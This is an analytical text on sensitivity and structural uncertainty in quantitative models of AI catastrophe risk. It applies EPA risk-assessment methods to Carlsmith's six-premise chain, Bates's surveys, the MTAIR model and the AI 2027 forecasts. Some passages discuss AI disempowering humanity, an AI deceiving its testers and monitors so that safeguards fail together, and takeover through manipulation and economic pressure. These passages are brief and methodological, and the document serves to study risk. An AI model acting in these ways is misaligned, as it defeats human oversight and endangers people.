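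AMTAIR represented Carlsmith's report as 23 items linked by 29 arrows, rather than as six premises. The decision to deploy a possibly misaligned system, for instance, depends on how strong the incentives are and on whether the AI is deceptive. The probability of deployment is 90 per cent with strong incentives and deception, 75 per cent with strong incentives alone, 60 per cent with deception alone and 30 per cent with neither.

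Tables like this need many numbers that authors never wrote down. An item with three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of eight combinations. The thesis's design chapter, *AMTAIR*, explains that the language model used Carlsmith's own estimates where he gave them and inferred reasonable values elsewhere. Some of the results are inconsistent. A published excerpt gives an overall probability of disempowerment of 20.8 per cent and a 95 per cent chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, which imply a 19.8 per cent risk of catastrophe, but the excerpt lists 5 per cent. The 20.8 per cent is the product of Carlsmith's probabilities for his first three premises, while his figure for disempowerment is 5.4 per cent. In the lawn example, the overall probabilities for the sprinkler and the wet grass appear to be swapped.

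People also find this step hard. Meyer asked two people with experience in formal logic to extract a network from a different paper on AI risk. They agreed almost completely on the structure, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points, twice the step used in the tornado plot for the running example.

The sensitivity results in the design chapter are illustrations rather than measurements. In one, a law requiring safety certification before deployment cuts the chance that companies deploy a misaligned system from 70 per cent to between 10 and 20 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from about 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. Multiplication alone would give roughly this result, since cutting any factor in a product to a quarter cuts the product to a quarter. The example doesn't test whether certification would also change the other probabilities.

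In Carlsmith's chain, moving alignment difficulty from 10 to 40 per cent quadruples the estimate of catastrophe, though both values are closer to 0.1 than to 0.9. Meyer argues in the chapter *Discussion* that precise values are often unnecessary, and that knowing whether a probability is closer to 0.1 or 0.9 can be enough for a decision. That may be true for some networks, but it is false for a chain like this one.

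Meyer acknowledges that networks also assume independence, in that nothing else links two items once their listed causes are known. One remedy is to add a hidden cause, such as a research culture that affects both the pace of AI progress and safety spending. Another is to calculate the highest and lowest results under different assumed correlations, which is close to EPA's instruction.

Both remedies deal mainly with links between events. Errors in the table entries can also be correlated, particularly when one language model filled in most of them. To test for that, an assessor would have to raise or lower many entries at once, as in the lockstep row for the six premises.

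## Changing the structure of the model

Every test so far has changed the numbers in an equation, or the links between them, but not the equation itself, which is also a judgement. Carlsmith described catastrophe as six steps that must all occur. Someone equally careful might have used three steps or two separate routes, or assumed that catastrophe happens unless people prevent it.

EPA wants assessors who try alternative models to compare the tails of the results as well as the middle, because two exposure models can give similar estimates for the typical resident and very different ones for the most exposed. The agency's considerations for choosing models include theoretical basis, peer review, verification studies and field tests. Assessors can't check a model of AI catastrophe against observations, as they can check a groundwater model against well samples, so the case for each alternative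 rests on argument.

### Pathway shares

The first screening step in *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* (2001), the Superfund volume that contains the hazard index example, is to calculate each pathway's share of the total risk. For a reasonable maximum exposure, water's share is the 87 per cent mentioned earlier. With central values, the index is only 0.30, and water's share in the table is 94 per cent.

The text beside that table wrongly states that water's share is 90 per cent or more in both cases and that both indices exceed 1. The first statement would be true if EPA had used the soil concentration it lists, which gives water about 94 and 97 per cent, but the second would still be false.

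Each pathway's share of the dose also varies from person to person. A worker gets more than half of the dose from soil if they drink half a litre of water a day and absorb 20 per cent of the chemical in it, but swallow as much soil as EPA's distribution allows and absorb 40 per cent of the chemical in that. *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* suggests recalculating the shares for every draw of a simulation, since a pathway that is minor on average may be major for some people.

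None of this can reveal a pathway that the assessor left out of the model. If the chemical also evaporated from hot water, workers would breathe it in, but the shares for water and soil would still add up to 100 per cent. Correlations and shares of variance have the same limit, because the computer calculates them from stored inputs and results, which include no data on a missing pathway.

An extra route to catastrophe shows how complete the blindness is. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe by some route outside Carlsmith's six premises, independent of them. If X is the product of the premises in one run, the new result is

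1 − (1 − X) × (1 − 0.03) = 0.03 + 0.97X

Every run's result is now 0.97 times the old one plus 3 percentage points. The runs keep the same order, so every rank correlation is unchanged. Each input's contribution to the variance shrinks by the same factor, so its share is unchanged too. An analyst who had only those charts could not tell which model had produced them, although the average risk has risen from 5.1 per cent to 8.0 per cent.

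### Adding a route

The sensitivity ratios do change once someone adds the route, and they change a lot. Raising any premise by 1 per cent used to raise the result by 1 per cent. Now it raises only the part of the result that comes from the premises:

sensitivity ratio = (0.97 × 5.14) / 7.98 = 0.62

Halving alignment difficulty halved the estimate in the original model, but in the larger model it lowers the estimate by less than a third, from 8.0 to 5.5 per cent. Refuting a premise outright would now lower the estimate to 3 per cent instead of zero.

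The added route also raises the median from a little over 3 per cent to a little over 6. No draw can now fall below 3 per cent, whereas almost a fifth used to fall below 1. The proportion of draws above 10 per cent rises from about 15 per cent to nearly 25. In the median draw the two routes contribute about equally, although the added route supplies only 37 per cent of the mean.

Independence is also an assumption here, but it makes fairly little difference to the total. The total would be 8.1 per cent if the two routes could never both occur, and 5.1 per cent if the second could occur only when the first did. Every other pattern of dependence gives a figure between those.

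The extra route might be that advanced systems take control by manipulation and economic pressure without ever causing a trillion dollars of damage, and so bypass Carlsmith's fourth premise. Or people might hand over decisions gradually until they could no longer take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for this possibility by writing the total probability of an existential outcome as the sum of two terms, one for outcomes that follow a civilisation-scale catastrophe and one for outcomes that happen without one. They point out that leaving out the second term means assuming its probability is zero.

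Another objection to multiplying all the factors together is that a single zero makes the whole result zero. That result is correct if the zero factor is a necessary step. But an AI system with no direct access to machinery can still influence the people who read its output, so a model that multiplied by "access" would wrongly give a risk of zero.

Carlsmith allowed a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe outside his premises. The 3 per cent used here is slightly higher, and neither figure is based on measurement.

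### Merging steps

Merging steps is the mildest structural change, because the model still multiplies the probabilities of its steps. Bates tried it on the survey simulation, reasoning that some steps might be too closely connected to sample separately. For instance, if AI disempowers humanity, a bad outcome may follow almost automatically, and an AI that people use for any real task may gain access to powerful resources through that use. Merging two pairs of steps reduced the model from six steps to four.

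The geometric mean hardly changed. Worlds with a very low risk became somewhat rarer, and results of around one in a million disappeared. Bates took this as evidence that minor changes to Carlsmith's model would produce similar findings.

Merging two steps means multiplying each respondent's two answers before drawing from them. This hardly affects the geometric mean, just as pairing the answers hardly affected it. The arithmetic almost guaranteed a stable figure, so not much can be concluded from it.

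A more informative test is to ask people the merged question afresh. Bates's direct question about the overall risk was the extreme case, and it gave a higher figure than multiplying the steps. The gap was wider among self-described experts (39.1 per cent when asked directly, against 29.6 per cent from multiplying). Carlsmith's three-premise version, by contrast, gave a slightly lower figure than his original.

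Merging steps can also change the ranking of the inputs without changing the estimate. Suppose the running example has three steps: advanced systems get built with strong incentives to use them (52 per cent), alignment is difficult (40 per cent), and the systems go on to cause a catastrophe (24.7 per cent). Each has a beta distribution with a + b = 4, as before. The mean is still 5.1 per cent, but the last step now has a first-order share of 41 per cent of the variance. The share for alignment difficulty has fallen from 25 to 20 per cent, with no new evidence about alignment.

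### Reversing the form

A chain like Carlsmith's treats safety as the default, since a single "no" at any step prevents catastrophe. One can also write a model in which catastrophe happens unless several things all go right, so that any one failure is enough. Carlsmith also restated each premise as its opposite in an appendix, but that kept the same logic and the same 5.1 per cent.

The next table compares the two forms, using six steps that each have an average probability of 80 per cent. In the first form the steps lead to catastrophe, and in the second they are safeguards that must all hold. Each step's probability is equally likely to be the lower or the higher value shown.

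| Probability of each step | Median risk if all six steps must occur | Median risk unless all six safeguards hold |
|---|---|---|
| 80% exactly | 26.2% | 73.8% |
| 70% or 90% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| 60% or 100% | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| Mean risk in every row | 26.2% | 73.8% |

Wider spread lowers the median in one column and raises it in the other, as it did in the earlier example of two problems. It lowers the median because a low value multiplied by a high one gives a smaller product than two middling values. For example, 0.6 × 1.0 is 0.60, while 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.64. In general, (m − d) × (m + d) = m² − d², so the product shrinks as the distance d from the mean m grows. The median run has three low steps and three high ones, which make three such pairs, and 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60 gives the 21.6 per cent.

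That product is the chance of catastrophe in the first form and the chance of survival in the second. Bates's finding that we probably live in a low-risk world therefore depended both on the form of the model and on using a statistic other than the mean. A similar simulation of six safeguards would have led to the conclusion that we probably live in a dangerous world.

### Adding time

Carlsmith's model has a deadline of 2070 but doesn't represent the timing of events before then, so it can't show whether a solution to the alignment problem might arrive before the catastrophe it would prevent. Bates addressed this in a second essay, an entry for an Open Philanthropy contest on AI. The essay compared the usual chain of steps to a hurdles race with only one runner, in which humanity loses if the runner clears every hurdle. Bates argued that the outcome depends on whether the solution or the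 catastrophe comes first.

The new model is a race between three possible outcomes: out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment that removes the danger completely, and unrelated disasters such as an asteroid or a permanent totalitarian state. Each step has a probability and takes time. Bates fixed the probabilities at the survey's averages and drew only the times at random from respondents' answers, so that any change in the result would come from the structure. The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 per cent.

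This is because the survey's median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, while its median for alignment was 2060. A model that uses only those medians always has alignment arriving a few years too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected alignment first, and a model that draws from all the answers includes futures in which that happens.

The same change can be made to the running example by hand. Suppose that catastrophe, if it is coming, arrives in 2055 on average and alignment in 2060, and that each date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years. If the two dates are independent, alignment comes first 41 per cent of the time, and the estimate falls from 5.1 to 3.0 per cent. If they have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because rapid AI progress brings both forward, alignment comes first 30 per cent of the time, and the estimate falls only to 3.6 per cent.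 With no spread in either date, it stays at 5.1 per cent.

Some of the reduction may not be real. Carlsmith already had the length of time available in mind when he put alignment difficulty at 40 per cent, and Bates's respondents may have done the same. If so, modelling the time available separately counts the chance of a timely solution twice. Some of the probability removed from AI catastrophe also moved to other bad outcomes, namely nuclear war and totalitarianism. Bates also modelled alignment as a single event that cuts the risk to zero, while conceding that it probably won't happen that way.

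The benefit also depends on how much time passes before AI is invented. When Bates moved the invention date from 2024 to 2070, the risk roughly halved. Time made much less difference when the dates were early, so this change to the model should only slightly lower the risk estimate for readers who expect very capable systems within a few years.

### The dispute over form

Some writers on AI risk think that splitting an estimate into a long chain of steps biases the answer downwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Part of the argument is that people hesitate to say 95 per cent about anything unusual, so their answers drift towards the middle. As Carlsmith warned, they may also not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate a later one. Six cautious answers of 50 per cent multiply to 1.6 per cent, but if the right answers were 90 per cent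 each, the product should have been 53 per cent.

A chain describes one way for things to go wrong, and each extra step makes the description narrower. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who reviewed Carlsmith's report, argues that there are many ways to reach disaster and few ways to avoid it. In his view, many groups are trying to build very powerful AI, any one of them might cause a catastrophe, and preventing it for good would require someone to build a safe system and use it to end the danger from the others.

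The number of systems can matter a great deal. Bates admits that the survey model assumes only one AGI is ever invented, and that containing one might not mean containing the next. Suppose a forecaster gave Carlsmith's numbers while picturing a single system. Let ten systems share the first three premises, which together have a probability of 20.8 per cent, and let each have its own independent 24.7 per cent chance of going through the last three. The risk is then 19.6 per cent, nearly four times the original. (Carlsmith's own wording covers all deployed systems together, so the correction would not apply to him.)

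Others object that a list of safeguards that must all hold is just as biased, in the opposite direction. Humanity has seldom met a threat with a complete plan. The Cold War powers avoided nuclear war without ever meeting all the conditions a cautious planner would have listed in 1950. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks that AI could similarly go well without good planning. People also tend to confuse warnings with forecasts. "This will happen unless we act" becomes "this will happen", and the forecaster leaves out the action that the warning was meant to provoke.

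The multiple-stage argument works against this form too. If forecasters hesitate to assign 95 per cent to a step towards disaster, they will also hesitate to assign it to a safeguard, and six safeguards at 50 per cent each give a 98 per cent chance of catastrophe. So the psychological half of Yudkowsky's case supports short models of either kind, rather than pessimism.

The remaining question is how safeguards work together. Suppose three independent safeguards each have a 60 per cent chance of working: developers test a system properly, monitors catch it misbehaving, and governments can shut it down. The table shows the chance of avoiding catastrophe under three assumptions.

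| How many of the three must work | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three | 21.6% |
| At least two | 64.8% |
| Any one | 93.6% |

The inputs are identical in all three rows. A pessimist who thinks each safeguard is essential and an optimist who thinks the safeguards back each other up could agree on every probability and still estimate the risk at 78 and 6 per cent respectively. Sensitivity analysis of the probabilities would not reveal this disagreement.

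The optimist's row also depends heavily on the safeguards being independent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that backup systems in general help only if they remain usable under the conditions that caused the first failure. An AI system that can deceive its testers might well deceive its monitors too. If the three safeguards always work or fail together, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 60 per cent in every row, so the choice of form does not affect the result.

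I expect most real cases to fall between the extremes, which is a reason to ask forecasters what would happen if a particular safeguard failed rather than which form they prefer.

### The AI 2027 growth curve

A public argument in 2025 shows how much the choice of a model's form can matter, even when there are data. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, came with a simulation of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job thirty times faster and more cheaply. One version of the simulation started from measurements by METR, an organisation that estimates the length of the longest tasks AI can complete reliably, measured by how long they take a person. The forecasters gave about a 40 per cent probability to exponential growth in task length and about 40 per cent to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

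In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal objects that the faster curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is a tenth shorter than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The starting task length does not affect that date. titotal reports that when a Reddit user cut it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulated arrival dates still peaked in mid-2026, with a median of 2035.

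Suppose a superhuman coder needs to manage tasks that take a person ten years. Under the faster curve, before any allowance for AI speeding up its own development, a system that starts with 15-minute tasks gets there in about 37 months, and one that starts with 15-nanosecond tasks gets there in about 45. Cutting the starting value by a factor of 60 billion therefore adds 8 months, compared with more than 13 years under ordinary exponential growth.

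An analyst who varied the starting value and found that it barely mattered would therefore have learned something about the curve but nothing about AI. The 10 per cent mattered a great deal, but the original simulation held it fixed, so it could not appear in any ranking of inputs. The data also did not determine which form of curve was right. When titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, they matched the points about equally well, but by 2030 one had gone to infinity and the other had reached tasks of a few months.

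Others had already been suspicious of the curve. *The practical value of flawed models* had set its probability to about zero in experiments with the code, but did not identify the full extent of its oddity. The forecasters paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and released a revised model in which the 10 per cent varied. They still held that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. The criticism does not rule that out, since a badly chosen curve can lead to a date that is roughly right.

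### Reporting more than one model

The simplest way to report structural uncertainty is to put the results from different model structures side by side. The next table does this for four versions of the running example, showing medians and upper tails as EPA suggests. The version with a clock uses the independent dates from the example above.

| Structure | Mean | Median | Draws above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
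| Six premises | 5.1% | 3.3% | about 15% |
| Three merged steps | 5.1% | about 3% | about 16% |
| Six premises and a separate 3% route | 8.0% | 6.2% | about 24% |
| Six premises and a race against alignment | 3.0% | 1.9% | about 5% |

The mean ranges from 3.0 to 8.0 per cent. By contrast, it had stayed at exactly 5.1 per cent when the disempowerment premise was given seven distributions with different shapes but the same mean.

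A table like this still covers only the structures that somebody thought of. EPA accepts that no assessor can account for every source of uncertainty, and asks assessors to state clearly which sources the analysis represents and which it leaves out. It allows a ranking in words where numbers aren't available. For the running example, an assessor might state that the premises cover power-seeking AI before 2070, that the extra route is a guess, and that the model leaves out catastrophes that people cause deliberately.

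The other method combines the models into one figure by giving each a weight. The computer first picks a model at random, according to the weights, and then draws that model's inputs, so the choice of model becomes an input like any other. The MTAIR team did something close to this. Their interactive version of Carlsmith's model adds inputs for what they call outside-view arguments, which compare AI risk with broader classes of events. These include the arguments that a more intelligent species tends to displace a less intelligent one and that past predictions of catastrophe have often been wrong.

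Users rate how much risk each argument implies, from 0 (none) to 1 (certain catastrophe), and then set the weights. The outside view has a fixed weight of 1, so a weight of 3 for the Carlsmith model makes it count three times as much. If the outside-view arguments implied a 20 per cent risk, simple averaging with that weight would raise Carlsmith's 5.1 per cent to 8.9 per cent. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which would give 12.6 per cent.

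EPA discourages averaging candidate input distributions with made-up weights, because this hides the differences between them. The objection is stronger for averaging models, whose results can differ much more. But anyone who has to act on the risk needs a single probability, which the weighted mean gives. An analyst can reasonably report each model's result first, then the weighted mean.

A model with a small weight can contribute most of the combined estimate. Suppose an assessor gives a weight of 60 per cent to the six-premise model, 30 per cent to the version with the extra route, and 10 per cent to the model of six safeguards that must all hold, which has an average risk of 73.8 per cent. The combined estimate is 12.9 per cent, which none of the three models produces on its own, and more than half of it comes from the safeguards model. If each safeguard is equally likely to have a 60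 or 100 per cent chance of holding, the choice of model accounts for 88 per cent of the variance.

The tornado plot should therefore include a bar for the weights. Halving alignment difficulty in the two models that contain it lowers the combined estimate from 12.9 to 10.6 per cent. Moving 5 points of weight from the safeguards model to the six premises lowers it to 9.4. Forecasters have argued about alignment difficulty for years and published their estimates, while the 10 per cent weight in this example is one assessor's guess.

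## When one person's judgement drives the result

More than half of the combined estimate above came from one assessor's guess of a 10 per cent weight. Principle 6 of EPA's 1997 document covers inputs of this kind. It allows assessors to use expert judgement, either to build an input's distribution or to choose plausible scenarios and analyse each one separately. But a distribution based only or mainly on judgement reflects the opinions of particular people and may be considerably biased. If the assessor doesn't document its source, readers may mistake it for hard data. When such a distribution appreciably affects the outcome, EPA calls it "critical to highlight this in the uncertainty characterization". The principle also underlies Condition 2, on documenting influential assumptions, so an assessor who ignores it risks failing a condition of acceptance.

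EPA takes its definition of an expert from a 1996 report on radiation protection. Under that definition, experts have superior knowledge from training and experience, and they have access to the relevant information and can use it. Their peers or the people running the study must also recognise them as qualified to judge at the level of detail required. Nobody has experience of an AI catastrophe, and the 14 respondents in the survey by Bates called themselves experts, some only "marginally".

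When an exposure model has one judged input among several measured ones, a warning about that input shows readers where to be careful. All six inputs in Carlsmith's estimate are judgements, so putting the same warning on each would help readers very little. The assessor could instead state who gave each number, when they gave it, and how far the result moves if another informed person's number replaces it. Here the statement might read: "Carlsmith gave all six probabilities in 2021, and the spreads around them are illustrative. Replacing only the disempowerment probability with the superforecasters' median would cut the estimate from 5.1 to 0.6 per cent."

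### How far the reviewers differ

The MTAIR team's interactive model shows the disagreement between Carlsmith's reviewers differently depending on its settings. If the user selects every reviewer and adds no distribution around their numbers, the median probability of catastrophe is 9.15 per cent. A few reviewers have no figure because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's division into six steps.

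To see a spread of results, the user selects the median of all reviewers and switches on "Reviewer's spread". The model then gives each of the six premises a logit-normal distribution, centred on the reviewers' median and with a width set by how much they disagree. It repeatedly draws a random value for each premise and multiplies the six values. About 10 per cent of the results exceed 17 per cent, and about 5 per cent exceed 27 per cent.

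The MTAIR team describes these as shares of experts, which is too literal. Bates found only ten reviews that gave their own probabilities, so one reviewer is a tenth of the sample and no group of reviewers can make up a twentieth. The upper tail therefore comes largely from the shape of the fitted curve. The model also draws the premises independently, so most of its results combine the views of several reviewers. Elsewhere the team shows a curve for the same quantity with half the results below 1 per cent and a tenth above 15. The same few reviews can yield a typical figure of 9 per cent or of less than 1, depending on how the analyst processes them.

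Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use Monte Carlo models to estimate the yearly damage from cyber attacks by criminals and states that use AI. Each run takes all its inputs from one expert, picked at random, so a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates are not mixed with other people's.

### Tracing a disagreement to its premises

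Bates published the average answers of all 42 survey respondents and of the 14 self-described experts, so readers can see where the two groups disagree, which is more useful than knowing only that they do.

| Premise | All 42 | 14 experts | Experts ÷ all | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% | 0.98 | −5% |
| Alignment is difficult | 72.8% | 75.6% | 1.04 | 8% |
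| People do not deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% | 1.11 | 23% |
| AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% | 1.01 | 2% |
| AGI goes on to disempower humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% | 1.33 | 62% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% | 1.04 | 10% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% | 1.58 | 100% |

The six ratios in the fourth column multiply to 1.58, so their logarithms add up to the logarithm of 1.58, which is 0.459. The ratio for disempowerment is 1.33, and its logarithm, 0.286, is 62 per cent of that total. Incentives has a negative share because the experts gave it a lower probability than the full group did.

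If the gap is measured in percentage points, the share explained by the disempowerment figure depends on which chain is changed. Putting the experts' figure into the full group's chain closes 57 per cent of the gap, while putting the full group's figure into the experts' chain closes 68 per cent. With logarithms, the share is the same either way.

Bates calls disempowerment the only major difference between the groups and says that it appears to drive "almost all" of the gap. It accounts for only 62 per cent, so "almost all" is too strong. Another 23 per cent comes from the premise about deliberate misuse, because the experts thought it less likely than the other group did that people would set AGI a catastrophic task on purpose. This greater trust in people raises their estimate because the survey counts only catastrophes from AI that is out of control.

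The 42 respondents include the 14 experts, which narrows the difference between the columns. If everyone answered every question, the averages imply that the other 28 put disempowerment at a little under 50 per cent and that their six premises multiply to about 14 per cent. Disempowerment then accounts for 64 per cent of the gap between these 28 and the experts, and deliberate misuse for a little over a fifth, so the overlap hardly affects how much of the gap is attributed to each premise.

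Another check is whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different people supply the numbers, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts. Applying the same calculation to the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters attributes 65 per cent of it to disempowerment, 30 per cent to damage and 27 per cent to the last premise. The other three premises, on which the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith, account for −22 per cent. Disempowerment comes first in both comparisons, though the groups and the questions differ. The order below it changes. Jackson and colleagues point out that a stable order shows that a model is coherent, not that it is accurate.

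Bates also compared the multiplied estimates with respondents' direct answers about the overall risk. The direct answers were higher (23.2 per cent for everyone and 39.1 per cent for the experts), but Bates considered them close enough to call the responses "quite internally valid". However, the same people gave both sets of answers, so a bias they share would affect both. The agreement also depends on averaging the answers for each premise before multiplying, since multiplying first gives only about 2.3 per cent.

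The choice of group matters more than this check. Bates preferred the full survey to the experts partly because its total was closer to the Future Fund's own estimate, which amounts to choosing a group by its answer. Bates also gives a better reason to be cautious about the experts, which is that people who find AI very worrying are the most likely to become experts in it.

### Testing one expert at a time

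To check whether one expert dominates the result, an assessor can run the model with each expert's estimates alone, and then with each expert left out. The next table shows the results for an invented panel of five, who each gave two probabilities.

| Expert | Unsafe systems are deployed | Catastrophe follows | Expert's own estimate | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2% | 1% | 23.3% |
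| B | 40% | 10% | 4% | 22.5% |
| C | 50% | 10% | 5% | 22.3% |
| D | 60% | 20% | 12% | 20.5% |
| E | 90% | 80% | 72% | 5.5% |

The five estimates average 18.8 per cent, but no expert's estimate is close to that. Leaving out A, B, C or D raises the average by a few points, while leaving out E cuts it to 5.5 per cent. The median is 5 per cent, and it stays between 4.5 and 8.5 per cent whichever expert is left out. A simulation that drew the two columns from different experts would average 14.2 per cent, and its results would not show that most of the risk comes from E's estimate.

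The assessor should report the result with and without E, and ask E for reasons. These findings don't justify discarding E, who may know something that the others don't. E's estimate is 14.4 times C's, and by the attribution method the second probability accounts for 78 per cent of that gap on the logarithmic scale, so the assessor should ask E about that probability in particular.

It also helps to know how sure E is. Barrett and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for a range around each estimate, then checked whether people gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The rank correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. A low value suggests that an expert doesn't treat disagreement with colleagues as a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show who is right, since the whole group may be far from the truth.

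### Testing the premise that matters most

Carlsmith's estimate comes from only one expert, so the assessor has to test the premises instead. One test replaces the probability of the most disputed premise with the lowest and highest values that informed people have given. For disempowerment, the superforecasters' median is 5 per cent and the average in Bates's expert survey is 76 per cent, though the survey asked a slightly different question. With the other five premises unchanged, the estimate of catastrophe ranges from 0.6 to 9.7 per cent.

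Another test works backwards from the decision. Suppose a funder would drop the subject if the risk were below 3 per cent and expand its work if the risk were above 10. The estimate is proportional to each premise, so the value at which the decision changes is

break-even value = current value × (threshold / current estimate)

For disempowerment and the lower threshold, this is 40 × (3 / 5.14), or 23 per cent.

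| Premise | Carlsmith | Value that gives 3% | Value that gives 10% | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 38% | impossible | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 47% | impossible | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 23% | 78% | 58% |
| Damage | 65% | 38% | impossible | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 23% | 78% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 55% | impossible | 40% |

"Impossible" means that even a probability of 100 per cent would leave the estimate below 10 per cent. Using the superforecasters' figure for any one of the last three premises takes the estimate below 3 per cent, while none of their higher figures could take it above 10. The decision at the 3 per cent threshold is therefore fragile. The decision at 10 per cent is fairly secure against a single error but not against two, because raising alignment difficulty and disempowerment to 56 per cent each is enough to reach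 it.

A break-even value, unlike a share of variance, doesn't depend on the inputs' spreads, so it also works for an input that the assessor entered as a single number. It still depends on the values assigned to the other five premises.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on Bates's claim that we very probably live in a low-risk world if we have at least a 60 per cent chance of containing an AI that tries to disempower humanity. A 60 per cent chance of containment leaves a 40 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. Combined with the survey's averages for the other premises, that gives a 13 per cent risk, far above the 3 per cent that Bates treats as the limit of a low-risk world. Containment would have to be about 91 per cent likely to bring the risk down to 3 per cent. Bates's claim comes from simulated runs, in which some other premise often happened to have a very low value.

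### What evidence could replace the judgement

EPA wants the ranking of inputs to guide data collection, such as taking more soil samples. Bates draws a similar conclusion and names containment as a good candidate for research, arguing that learning we live in a low-risk world could save trillions of dollars in precautions.

Analysts cannot sample AI disempowerment as they can sample soil. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues observe that these catastrophes have not happened, and that the near misses that might stand in for them are poorly documented. Waiting for a catastrophe to test the models would defeat their purpose.

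Jackson and colleagues propose validating parts of a model instead. Randomised trials can measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers complete a task, and the assessor can compare the result with the model's estimate. This suits models of misuse, because people can attempt the steps under controlled conditions. It would help less with Carlsmith's fifth premise. Experiments might show whether a system evades a particular safeguard, but the premise also depends on how governments and companies would respond after a trillion dollars of damage.

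More evidence about AI itself might not settle the matter either. The MTAIR team points to a forecasting exercise in which superforecasters and AI safety specialists agreed on many forecasts of AI progress but still disagreed about catastrophe after discussing it. The superforecasters seem to have distrusted arguments about AI risk more generally, and better forecasts of progress would not remove that distrust.

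A break-even value shows whether a study could change a decision. Suppose the best available study of containment could move disempowerment by 10 points in either direction. The estimate would then be between 3.9 and 6.4 per cent, on the same side of both thresholds as before. The study might be worth doing for other reasons, but it wouldn't by itself change the funder's decision.

### How recent models of AI risk collect judgements

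If judgement is unavoidable, assessors can at least collect it carefully. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert works alone at first and gives four numbers for every input:

- a best guess
- the lowest plausible value
- the highest plausible value
- their confidence that the truth lies between those two

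The experts then discuss their reasons as a group and revise their answers privately. A computer fits a distribution to each person's numbers and combines the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities with supporting reasons, after falsifying three of the probabilities and the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. That is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, in a field with many real incidents to draw on. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, warn that an expert may overestimate a risk because of a recent, prominent failure. Group discussion could spread that error as easily as correct it.

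This work also takes a lot of experts' time. For a single model of ransomware attacks on small businesses, Barrett and colleagues needed 50 sets of estimates from each expert. They approached 43 people and nine agreed. One of them gave a figure three times lower than the baseline for attacks without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

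For their other eight models they had a language model play five different experts. Its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage they do, were up to 70 per cent lower, and its implied increase in total risk was sometimes less than a tenth of the human figure. Jackson and colleagues are also concerned that such estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks the assessor is trying to measure.

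The published sensitivity results of Barrett and colleagues therefore mostly describe a language model's judgement. Barrett and colleagues attribute the change in risk to four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. They use the same division of logarithms as above, but divide by the total size of the changes, ignoring signs. On that basis, disempowerment would account for 57 per cent of the survey gap instead of 62. No factor was consistently the main driver across the nine models, and attempts per attacker was never the main driver.

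Some factors had negative shares, as if AI made attackers less effective. Barrett and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that current tools would hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average by removing the high values. An attribution chart doesn't show whether the risk really fell or somebody described their uncertainty differently.

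They also compared the whole distribution of losses with the distribution that remains once one factor is known, a measure called Borgonovo's delta. No single factor explained the spread on its own, and all four contributed to a similar degree.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, have assessors place each scenario in a broad band of likelihood instead of giving it a precise probability. Assessors must also record the quality of the evidence and how sensitive the result is to critical assumptions. Team members make independent estimates and compare their reasoning where the estimates differ widely. The team then keeps the highest remaining estimate to avoid understating the risk.

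That rule is defensible for screening, where missing a danger is a serious error. But it lets the most worried assessor decide the result whenever the team still disagrees after discussion. For the invented panel, the result would be whichever band contains E's 72 per cent, although the other four experts gave 12 per cent or less.
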